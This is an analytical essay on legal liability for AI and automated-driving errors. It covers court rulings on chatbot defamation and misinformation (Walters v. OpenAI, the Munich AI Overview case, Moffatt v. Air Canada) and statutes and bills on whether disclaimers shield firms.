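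The appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has filed a brief with allies supporting Tesla. They call the punitive damages excessive and object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The objection to that duty has some merit, because a jury could decide years later that a car needed equipment that hardly any maker offered when it was sold. But if the law required only common features, no carmaker would have a legal reason to be the first to monitor drivers properly. The objection is also weaker for driver attention, because NHTSA compared Tesla with other carmakers and called it an industry outlier, although competitors may not have been as far ahead when McGee's car was built.

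Benavides and Angulo weren't Tesla's customers, so they had no chance to read a warning or to get a lower price in return for the risk they faced. Even Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt that liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products, would keep it for people in their position.

### Comparing the remedies

The outcomes of these cases don't support ranking renaming and repair as successes and reminders as a failure, because the authorities were answering different questions.

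| Case | Question | What changed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV | Did the names mislead buyers? | The wording | DMV dropped the suspension |
| Recall 23V838 | Did weak controls on drivers make the cars unsafe? | Warnings and limits on drivers | NHTSA is checking the remedy |
| Smart Summon | Were the crashes serious enough for further action? | How cars detect obstacles | NHTSA closed the inquiry |
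| Waymo school buses | Did the cars' behaviour make them unsafe? | How cars respond to buses | NHTSA is checking the remedy |
| Benavides | Who should pay for one crash? | No change ordered | Tesla has appealed |

Renaming worked because the DMV was checking names. Smart Summon moved cars slowly around car parks, so even a mediocre repair might have been enough. If NHTSA had applied the DMV's test to Autopilot, a more modest name could have closed the case in 2024 without changing how drivers behaved.

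A crash rate would allow a fairer comparison, but even Tesla can't calculate a complete one. According to NHTSA, the company mostly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Competitors mainly rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla can appear more dangerous just because it learns of a larger share of its crashes.

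The contrast between Tesla and Waymo also has more than one explanation. Waymo has no driver to warn, but it also owns its cars, collects their data and gets the traffic tickets. It might repair faults quickly for those reasons even if someone sat behind the wheel. Tesla sells most of its cars to people who then share the blame for crashes, as McGee did.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. A reminder wasn't much quicker to deliver than a repair would have been, because both arrive as software. Tesla's recall had reached about 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024. The hard part of a repair is working out how to make the car drive better, and a firm can put that off by reminding drivers to supervise. Regulators don't have to accept the delay. Since October 2025, NHTSA has been investigating traffic violations by Full Self-Driving itself in 2.9 million cars, even though drivers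 are supposed to supervise the system.

Tesla's Cybercab will soon allow a better test. It began commercial trips in Austin in September 2026 and has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If the same fault appears in the Cybercab and in Tesla's supervised cars, regulators can see whether the company repairs it as quickly in the supervised cars, where it can still blame the driver.

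## Court decisions on false AI answers

Benavides and Angulo never had the chance to read Tesla's warnings. People whom a chatbot falsely accuses don't have that chance either, because any warning goes to the person who asked the question. In two of the three best-known rulings on false AI answers, the firm faced a claim from someone other than the person who read the answer.

| Case | False answer | What the reader could see | Who sued | Result |
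| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia, May 2025) | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Repeated warnings about errors | The radio host | OpenAI won |
| Munich Regional Court I (May 2026) | Two publishers had links to scams | An "AI" label and links to sources | The publishers | Google must stop repeating most of the claims |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia, February 2024) | Passengers could claim a discount after flying | A link to the correct rule | The passenger who asked | Air Canada must pay C$812 |

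### What the readers saw

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, recounts the exchange. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it couldn't open links. After Riehl tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began.

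Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He was also on the foundation's board, so he was well placed to check. Within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false, and he published nothing.

The Munich case began in January 2026 with a search for a publisher's online shop, to which Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". According to the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026), the AI Overview that appeared began with "Yes", said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The overview's first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with that business.

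Readers of the overview saw a heading that identified it as AI-generated, icons that opened the sources, and a menu with more information. Nothing in the overview suggested that it might be wrong.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount in time, but Air Canada refused. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

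### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that were each enough to decide the case.

Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer "as describing actual facts" about Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes that wording from Georgia's test. Riehl had received repeated warnings, ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the document, and he knew that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses".

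The result could have been different if the reader had been someone using ChatGPT for the first time to find out whether Walters was honest. That person would have had less reason to doubt the answer and no foundation to call to check it.

Even Riehl may not have dismissed the accusation at once. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted him as testifying that it was "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". A business partner also thought it could be true. Riehl testified that he knew it was false only after speaking to the foundation's founder. A plaintiff's brief quotes the testimony that most helps the plaintiff, but this testimony suggests that Riehl was undecided until he checked. If the warnings prompted him to check, they worked, though few readers could check by asking the supposed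 accuser.

On the second ground, Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he offered neither. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, making any developer that ran such a model liable for its mistakes, however careful the developer was.

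Cason also treated Walters as a public figure, who has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to prevent errors and to warn users, and Walters called nobody to contradict this. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, credits the victory to both the error prevention and the warnings.

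This second ground gives a firm some reason to improve its product, because the firm has to show that it tried. But the court compares the firm's effort with that of other firms, and doesn't have to ask how often the product is wrong. Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it. If every chatbot got 4% of its answers wrong, each maker could show that it was no worse than the rest.

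The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had not first asked for a retraction.

OpenAI would therefore have won even if it had never warned anyone. The ruling comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but other firms can use the same argument. If clear warnings are enough to defeat a claim, a firm that gives them doesn't need to show that it tried to reduce errors. According to Eric Goldman's blog, there is no point in bringing such cases if disclaimers do defeat liability.

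### "Users can check"

In Munich, Google argued that readers could compare the overview with its sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that both might be true, but it held that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines. Many people read only the front page, so a correction inside the paper doesn't excuse a false headline that makes sense on its own.

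The judges also noticed a commercial problem with Google's argument. An AI Overview saves people from opening the links, so it would lose much of its value if everyone considered it unreliable and opened every link anyway. In the first section's terms, Google wanted high actual trust and low entitled trust. The court tied entitled trust to actual trust by letting readers trust the overview as far as its purpose required.

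Air Canada made a similar argument and lost. The tribunal asked why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and found no reason for Moffatt to know which part was accurate. Air Canada also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission."

Neither firm had put a clear warning next to its false answer, so the decisions don't settle what effect such a warning would have had. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never submitted them, and the tribunal refused to rely on its description of them. Air Canada might have done better with the same chatbot if it had prepared its case better.

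The decisions also impose different duties. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it failed to take reasonable care to keep its statements to customers accurate. The Munich publishers didn't have to show fault because they wanted an order to stop the statements. German law generally requires fault for damages, so the ruling doesn't mean Google would have to pay for every false overview.

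Moffatt's award of C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, was too small to put much pressure on an airline. If one in 20 customers misled in this way took Air Canada to the tribunal and won the same award, the airline would pay an average of about C$41 per misled customer, including interest and fees. Each customer would have lost C$651, most of it extra fare collected by the airline. Air Canada had a better reason to correct the chatbot once Moffatt's complaint had revealed the error, because changing one wrong answer costs very little. In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

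Moffatt is a small-claims decision and binds no other court, but lawyers in other countries use it as a guide. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write that South African courts could plausibly adopt its reasoning. They know of no reported South African case that has tested the question.

### Would a prominent warning have saved Google?

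The Google overview in the Munich case had an "AI" label but no notice that it might be wrong, and the court gave this as one reason readers had no cause to check it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, goes too far in reading the judgment as a finding that Google's disclaimer was not enough. A future defendant could add a notice and argue that its case is different.

German law gives that argument some support. The court wrote that a statement's meaning depends on its wording, its context and the circumstances readers can recognise. A bold line reading "This summary may contain serious errors" would be part of the context.

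A notice of that kind would probably not have changed the result. The court held Google directly liable mainly because the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had organised the material in its own way and added claims that appeared in none of the sources, and only Google controlled how it did so. A warning would not change these facts. The court also banned the accusation even though the overviews were already partly hedged, with one referring to an "alleged" scam and the other to "indications" of one.

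A more specific warning might have worked. After the publishers complained, Google's overviews changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business of a similar description. This was closer to a fix than a disclaimer because it corrected the false impression. Google said machine learning had revised the text. The court granted the order anyway, because Google had not formally promised to stop and couldn't rule out the old claims returning.

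The court also said Google could fix errors before anyone complained, by comparing each overview with the pages it was based on. Google has plenty of room to improve, since in Oumi's tests the linked pages often didn't fully support even the correct answers.

A Berlin ruling suggests that AI firms face less legal risk when their answers stay close to the sources. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares it with the Munich case, decided four days earlier. A perfume maker had objected to AI Overviews that directed people to cheaper imitations. Google won, partly because each statement had a link to a matching search result. The comparison isn't exact, since the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trademark to promote its own goods. SKW Schwarz still concludes that the further an AI answer departs from its sources, the more likely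 courts are to treat it as the provider's own statement.

The Munich order against Google is interim, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that it was not yet final. Google told *Xpert.Digital* in June 2026 that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal. A related question may reach Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) reports that the appeal court in Hamm found a similar responsibility for AI output under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court.

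### The person the answer is about

The publishers could not have protected themselves by reading a warning shown to the chatbot's users. Market pressure doesn't protect them either, because even well-informed users have no reason to pay less for a chatbot that damages a stranger's reputation.

Even a warning that readers believe may do little to protect a person or business that an AI answer falsely accuses. For example, someone who wants a magazine subscription might read that the publisher runs a scam, and a notice might convince them that the accusation has only a one in five chance of being true. They could investigate, but subscribing to another magazine is easier, so the publisher loses the sale even though the reader has very little trust in the answer.

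The Munich court also found a legal gap. The publishers couldn't sue the websites that the AI had drawn on, because those websites had never made the accusation. Google argued that, like an ordinary search engine, it should have to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. But some false claims become clearly false only after an investigation, and under Google's rule nobody would have to stop them.

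Relying on complaints also works only if victims learn what the AI has told other people. Inforrm, a media law blog, points out that answers vary between users and that only one person may see a particular answer. The Munich publishers knew about the accusations against them and still had trouble getting Google to act. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers sent the complaint again, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A search on February 10 had produced much the same accusations.

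Complaints also matter in the most important American ruling since the Munich decision, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). On July 24, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025. He says he had complained publicly to Google since 2023 and had written to its legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared.

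Google relied on Walters to argue that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person could believe the AI's answers, and showed that it had not acted with malice. Adams declined to decide either point without evidence of what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties gathered such evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the accusation, so a sceptical reader like Riehl would help Google less there.

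A general disclaimer is a weak defense against someone who has already reported the error. In the Walters case, OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company could have known this particular answer would be false. Google will find that harder to argue if Starbuck's letters described the same accusations. If liability depended on such letters, firms would have a reason to fix errors that victims report, but little reason to look for errors themselves.

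Starbuck is still far from winning. At this stage Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, including that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. That figure came from the AI itself, which Starbuck says invents things. As a public figure, he will also have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped a similar case against Meta, so no court will rule on it.

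### How much weight a disclaimer deserves

Those who would give disclaimers weight can point to ordinary conversation, where listeners treat "Someone told me he was arrested, but I haven't checked" differently from "He was arrested". AEI also argues that the Walters ruling encourages firms to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. A newspaper that printed the chatbot's accusation without checking it could still be liable.

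Walters argued that OpenAI was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story while admitting it may not be true. If a sprinkling of disclaimers were enough, he wrote, "the law of libel would be very different indeed". He cited a Georgia appeals case holding that calling a book a novel doesn't protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person.

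He also argued that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods. He quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason rejected the argument because knowing that some answers will be false isn't the same as knowing that a particular one is. That seems right, and the opposite rule would have punished firms for being honest about errors.

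Walters has the better argument on the main point when the warning is general. Context matters because it affects how readers understand a statement. In the experiments on warnings, ChatGPT's standard notice did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence on readers. The notice therefore can't have done much to change what an answer means to them.

A defender of disclaimers could reply that the legal test is how a reasonable reader would understand the answer, and that a reasonable reader heeds warnings. This standard is fair to apply to users who sue over their own losses, since they could have been more careful. It is much less fair in a defamation case, where the user's carelessness harmed someone else.

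The first ground in Walters protected OpenAI because Riehl knew how unreliable ChatGPT was. Inforrm expects this reasoning to weaken as people come to trust AI more, since they will be more likely to take its answers as fact. A firm would thus have the best defence while its product had a bad reputation, and would lose some of that protection as the product improved, though it would also have fewer false statements to defend.

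If disclaimers don't protect firms, liability could force useful products off the market. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Liability* that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every Google search produces a summary. It also assumes an error rate of about 10%, measured on test questions, holds for real searches. Schneier acknowledges that most errors are harmless. Only a small share would damage anyone's reputation.

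Cason took this worry seriously, but the Munich court was not persuaded by Google's unsupported claim that liability would make AI in search impossible. The two courts were considering different burdens, because Walters sought damages and the publishers sought an order that Google stop repeating particular falsehoods. A firm can survive many such orders, especially if it can correct the falsehoods efficiently.

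Schneier argues that a company should be liable for errors in AI summaries because it would be liable for the same errors if it had hired people to write them. Excusing the company because it used AI would reward it for replacing careful writers with a cheaper, less accurate system. The argument is strongest for firms like Google and Air Canada, which publish answers under their own names. It applies less clearly to a developer whose model another company has adapted, because the other company may have introduced the error.

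### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been much more willing to hold users responsible. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca, an injury suit against an airline. They had filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, was not a party to the case. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the two lawyers for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

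It makes sense to put this duty on lawyers, because they have access to the databases and the court relies on them to look up what they cite. If an error carries a large enough penalty, lawyers also have a reason to pay more for research tools that don't invent cases. Opposing lawyers look up the citations too, so they find the errors, which can damage a tool's reputation. This gives companies that sell legal software a reason to make it more reliable. The maker of a general chatbot has less reason to do so, because lawyers are a small part of its market.

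The penalties haven't stopped lawyers from filing citations invented by AI. In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and observed that there would be fewer such incidents if fines and embarrassment worked. If some trained lawyers don't check a chatbot's answers even with their careers at stake, it is hard to believe that ordinary users will do so because a notice tells them to. People who represent themselves in court are also responsible for what they file, and they often have no legal database to check it against.

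## Laws and bills that decide whether a warning is enough

In cases like Walters and Moffatt, courts had to decide how much a disclaimer mattered after a false answer had already caused trouble. Lawmakers can decide this in advance, but they disagree about whether a warning is enough.

Suppose a man with back pain asks a general-purpose chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) he can take in a day, and it gives him twice the safe limit. The answer comes with the standard notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and that he should check important information. He follows the answer for a week and damages his liver. Under some rules the notice would defeat his claim, while under others he could win by showing that the firm could reasonably have prevented the error. In the EU, a firm can't use a notice to escape liability for a defective product.

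### Rules that let a warning suffice

The best-known American version is comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1965. Under comment j, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. Restatements become law only where courts adopt them, so the rule differs between states, and some courts have since rejected comment j.

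The man would probably lose under this rule. The correct dose was on the packet, so the chatbot was safe for anyone who followed the notice. But he could argue that the notice was too vague to count as a warning about doses.

Other chatbot users would have a better argument. Comment j protects a product only if it is safe for people who follow the warning, and in the experiments on checking, people caught only about a third of the AI's errors. A firm could hardly claim that its chatbot was safe for a user who checked an answer about tenancy law and still missed the error.

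A warning costs little and lets careful people keep using a product that a stricter rule might force off the market. Comment j's assumption that people heed warnings can also help injured people. If a firm gave no warning, many American courts presume that the victim would have heeded one, which makes it easier to prove that the omission caused the harm.

A warning can give a company more protection when a statute requires it. US cigarette packets began carrying a federal health warning in 1966, and in 1969 Congress barred states from imposing their own health requirements on advertising for cigarettes that carried it. Rose Cipollone died of lung cancer in 1984 after smoking for 42 years, and her family's case, Cipollone v. Liggett Group, reached the US Supreme Court in 1992. The court's lead opinion held that the 1969 law blocked claims that later advertisements should have warned smokers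 more clearly, but not claims that the companies had lied or broken an express promise.

The label alone did not block those claims. In the same opinion, the court found that the original 1965 law, which required a label but had a narrower clause about state rules, did not block lawsuits for damages. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934* would require warnings on generative AI. If Congress passed a similar law with a clause like the one from 1969, that clause could stop people from arguing that the firm should have warned them about drug doses, even though the required notice had no detectable effect in experiments.

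The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers whose products make errors while a licensed professional is using them to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's training, testing and performance, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and ways of failing. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or the discovery of a serious new problem.

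If a hospital pharmacist had asked about the painkiller and passed the wrong dose to a patient, the developer would be immune as long as it had met these conditions and had not been reckless. The patient could still sue the pharmacist or the hospital.

Lummis argues for the bill on the grounds that professionals have a duty to understand their tools and need information from developers to do so. According to a statement quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site, developers would get immunity "only if they publicly release a model card and key design specifications". A pharmacist also knows things the developer can't, such as the patient's weight and other medicines. The experiments on checking give this argument mixed support, since cardiologists usually caught a model's fabrications but physicians using CORA missed most of its errors.

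The bill sets no minimum accuracy. A developer could report that one in 50 of its dosage answers was wrong and keep its immunity, unless a court thought it reckless to sell such a product. The model card has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a vague one is enough if the whole industry publishes vague ones.

Still, the bill could reward reliability if hospitals used the documents to choose between products. A hospital that paid for every error would have good reason to spend more on a tool that made fewer. But it would need comparable figures, and the bill doesn't require developers to run the same tests. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026, six months after the effective date Lummis had wanted.

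### Rules against claiming too much

Deception law punishes a firm for claiming more than its product delivers. The firm can comply by improving the product, but claiming less is usually cheaper. Tesla did this in California when it changed the names of its driving systems.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests found it was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. The FTC's order required Workado to have evidence for any future accuracy claims but did not require it to improve the detector.

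Texas had reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised less than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000, a rate the state's attorney general considered likely to be inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor. It also agreed to tell customers about its products' known limitations, which is closer to a targeted warning.

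Supporting a claim like the one Pieces made takes a lot of testing. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Pieces could avoid that work by no longer advertising an error rate.

Deception law can still push firms to improve their products if buyers see a true accuracy figure. Hardly anyone would pay for a detector advertised as 53% accurate, so its maker would have to improve it or lose sales. Without such a law, a firm with a better detector would gain little from advertising its accuracy, because competitors could invent a higher figure. But the law lets a firm replace a false figure with a vague phrase like "helps you spot AI writing", which is true of almost any detector and gives buyers nothing to compare.

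Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in October 2026. The states accuse it of deceiving adults and hurting children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). OpenAI could answer the deception claim by describing ChatGPT more modestly, but that would not answer the claim about children, because an accurate description doesn't stop a chatbot from harming a child.

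The man with the painkiller would get little help from deception law unless the firm had promoted its chatbot as a source of medical advice.

### Rules that put repair first

Comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, rejects comment j's assumption that people heed warnings. It points out that users may not receive a warning, may not be paying attention, or may have too little reason to obey it. A warning is therefore normally enough only if the firm could not reasonably have adopted a safer design.

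In one of the comment's illustrations, a worker loses his balance on the back of a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck carries a large red warning to keep hands and feet away. The worker can still argue that the truck should have had a guard, because no warning can stop a person from slipping.

The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998). A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, ignoring a label on the tyre that warned against this, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld his verdict because the jury had found that the tyre could have had a safer design, which competitors already used.

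The chatbot's notice would therefore not end the man's case under comment l. He would have to show that the firm could reasonably have prevented the error, perhaps by checking every dose against a drug database before displaying it, or by declining to give doses. His case would be much stronger if a competitor already did either. He would probably need an expert witness, which is expensive. If he could not identify a better design, the notice might still protect the firm.

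Under this approach, a firm only has to make repairs that are reasonable, and warnings are reserved for the dangers that remain. This leaves much open to dispute, since a developer and an injured user will rarely agree on what was reasonable.

The EU's AI Act applies the same order to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and give information to the organisations that use the system. For example, the maker of an AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency would first have to reduce the system's errors, then perhaps have a nurse confirm each low ranking, and also tell the hospital which kinds of patient the system tends to misjudge.

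An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final text requires them to do what is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". In most cases, the provider makes that judgement itself.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system in the first group that is already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards or if public authorities use it.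 Systems used by public authorities have until August 2030. A firm could therefore avoid the duty to repair by releasing its system early and avoiding substantial changes.

Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required device makers to first reduce risks as far as possible through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then provide warnings and training.

Neither set of rules is likely to cover the painkiller answer. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery, but not health questions to a general chatbot. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and regulators judge that intention from the maker's instructions and advertising. A firm that writes "not for medical use" in its terms can help keep its chatbot outside the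 rules that would make it put fixing faults before warning about them. This defence is much weaker if the firm also advertises the chatbot for health questions.

Under a California law signed in September 2026, according to Levy, chatbot developers must work out how their products could harm children and document their efforts to remove those dangers. They must also undergo an independent audit.

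### The European rule that a warning can't cure a defect

The EU's directive on defective products, whose test of defectiveness underlies the idea of entitled trust, goes further than comment l. It doesn't require an injured person to identify a safer design, and a firm can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". Courts must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. So an AI maker that expects users to skip checking its answers can't treat every unchecked answer as the user's own fault.

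The directive also forbids contract clauses that limit or exclude the firm's liability, so a limit like Microsoft's $10 would have no effect on these claims. National laws cannot cap the damages either. The directive's 1985 predecessor already banned such clauses. The main change for AI firms is that the new directive expressly covers software.

To win, the man would have to prove his injury, a defect, and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier. If the firm refused to hand over relevant evidence, the court would presume a defect. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, he would have to show only that a defect was likely, and he would not have to explain how the AI worked. The court would also presume a defect if the firm had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The delay to the AI Act weakens this directive too, because fewer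 such rules will apply until December 2027.

The firm could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Its notice telling every user that the chatbot makes mistakes would undermine this defence, because it would be hard to claim that those mistakes were undiscoverable.

A more promising defence is that the wrong dose was "information", which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar error under the 1985 directive. A reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* left grated horseradish on her foot for about three hours because the health column had printed "two to five hours" instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault was in the advice and not in the physical paper. The man could reply that a columnist writes the advice in a newspaper,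 whereas the chatbot's own software produced the wrong dose. No court seems to have decided which argument is better.

A warning can still reduce what the firm pays, because courts may cut an award if the injured person was partly at fault. In the economic example, the firm would no longer make the repair if courts blamed users for more than about 60% of their injuries.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that people don't use solely for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, damage to reputation, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses caused by an AI agent. The directive would not change this practice, because the customers lose only money. A firm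 whose errors mostly cost people money would gain little under it by fixing them.

To avoid discouraging improvements, the directive provides that a better version doesn't by itself prove the old one was defective, so a firm can fix its chatbot without conceding the man's case. The firm also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person can't sue a private firm under a directive alone, so people in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on its existing law. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules until their makers substantially modify them, but most firms release new models so often that this will soon matter little.

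Supporters of strict liability argue that the manufacturer knows the product best and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Green member of the European Parliament makes the case more bluntly, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Critics usually object that firms will withdraw useful products or raise prices, especially if they can't predict what error rate a court will accept, which the directive doesn't specify.

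Lawmakers are now arguing about the losses the directive does not cover. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI firm was at fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for such a law.

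### American bills against disclaimers

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as S5668, a business whose chatbot stands in for a human representative could not disclaim liability for misleading or incorrect information that costs a user money or causes other demonstrable harm. Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would not be enough to avoid liability.

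Air Canada's chatbot would have been a typical case under S5668. The airline could still have avoided liability by correcting the information and refunding Moffatt within 30 days of his complaint. That would have spared both sides a lawsuit, but the airline would have paid only the customers who complained.

The 30-day exception doesn't apply when the wrong information leads to bodily harm, so the man with the painkiller would be in a stronger position than Moffatt. But the bill mostly bars disclaimers and doesn't spell out when a wrong answer makes a firm liable, so the man might still have to prove negligence. The bill also exempts developers that license their technology to another business, so an airline would be responsible for its chatbot rather than the maker of the underlying model.

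BillTrack50's *NY S05668* shows the bill back in committee in January 2026. Some of its provisions on companion chatbots, which simulate personal relationships, became law through the state budget, according to Gonzalez (2025) in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*.

New York State Senate bill S7263, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has advanced further but is now much weaker. The original version, described in Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, would have let users sue if a chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, regardless of any notice on the screen.

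Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill would leave courts to guess where lawful information ended and professional practice began. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee backed the bill but warned that covering professions from law to interior design could deter legitimate uses of AI. It suggested starting with the professions where mistakes are most dangerous.

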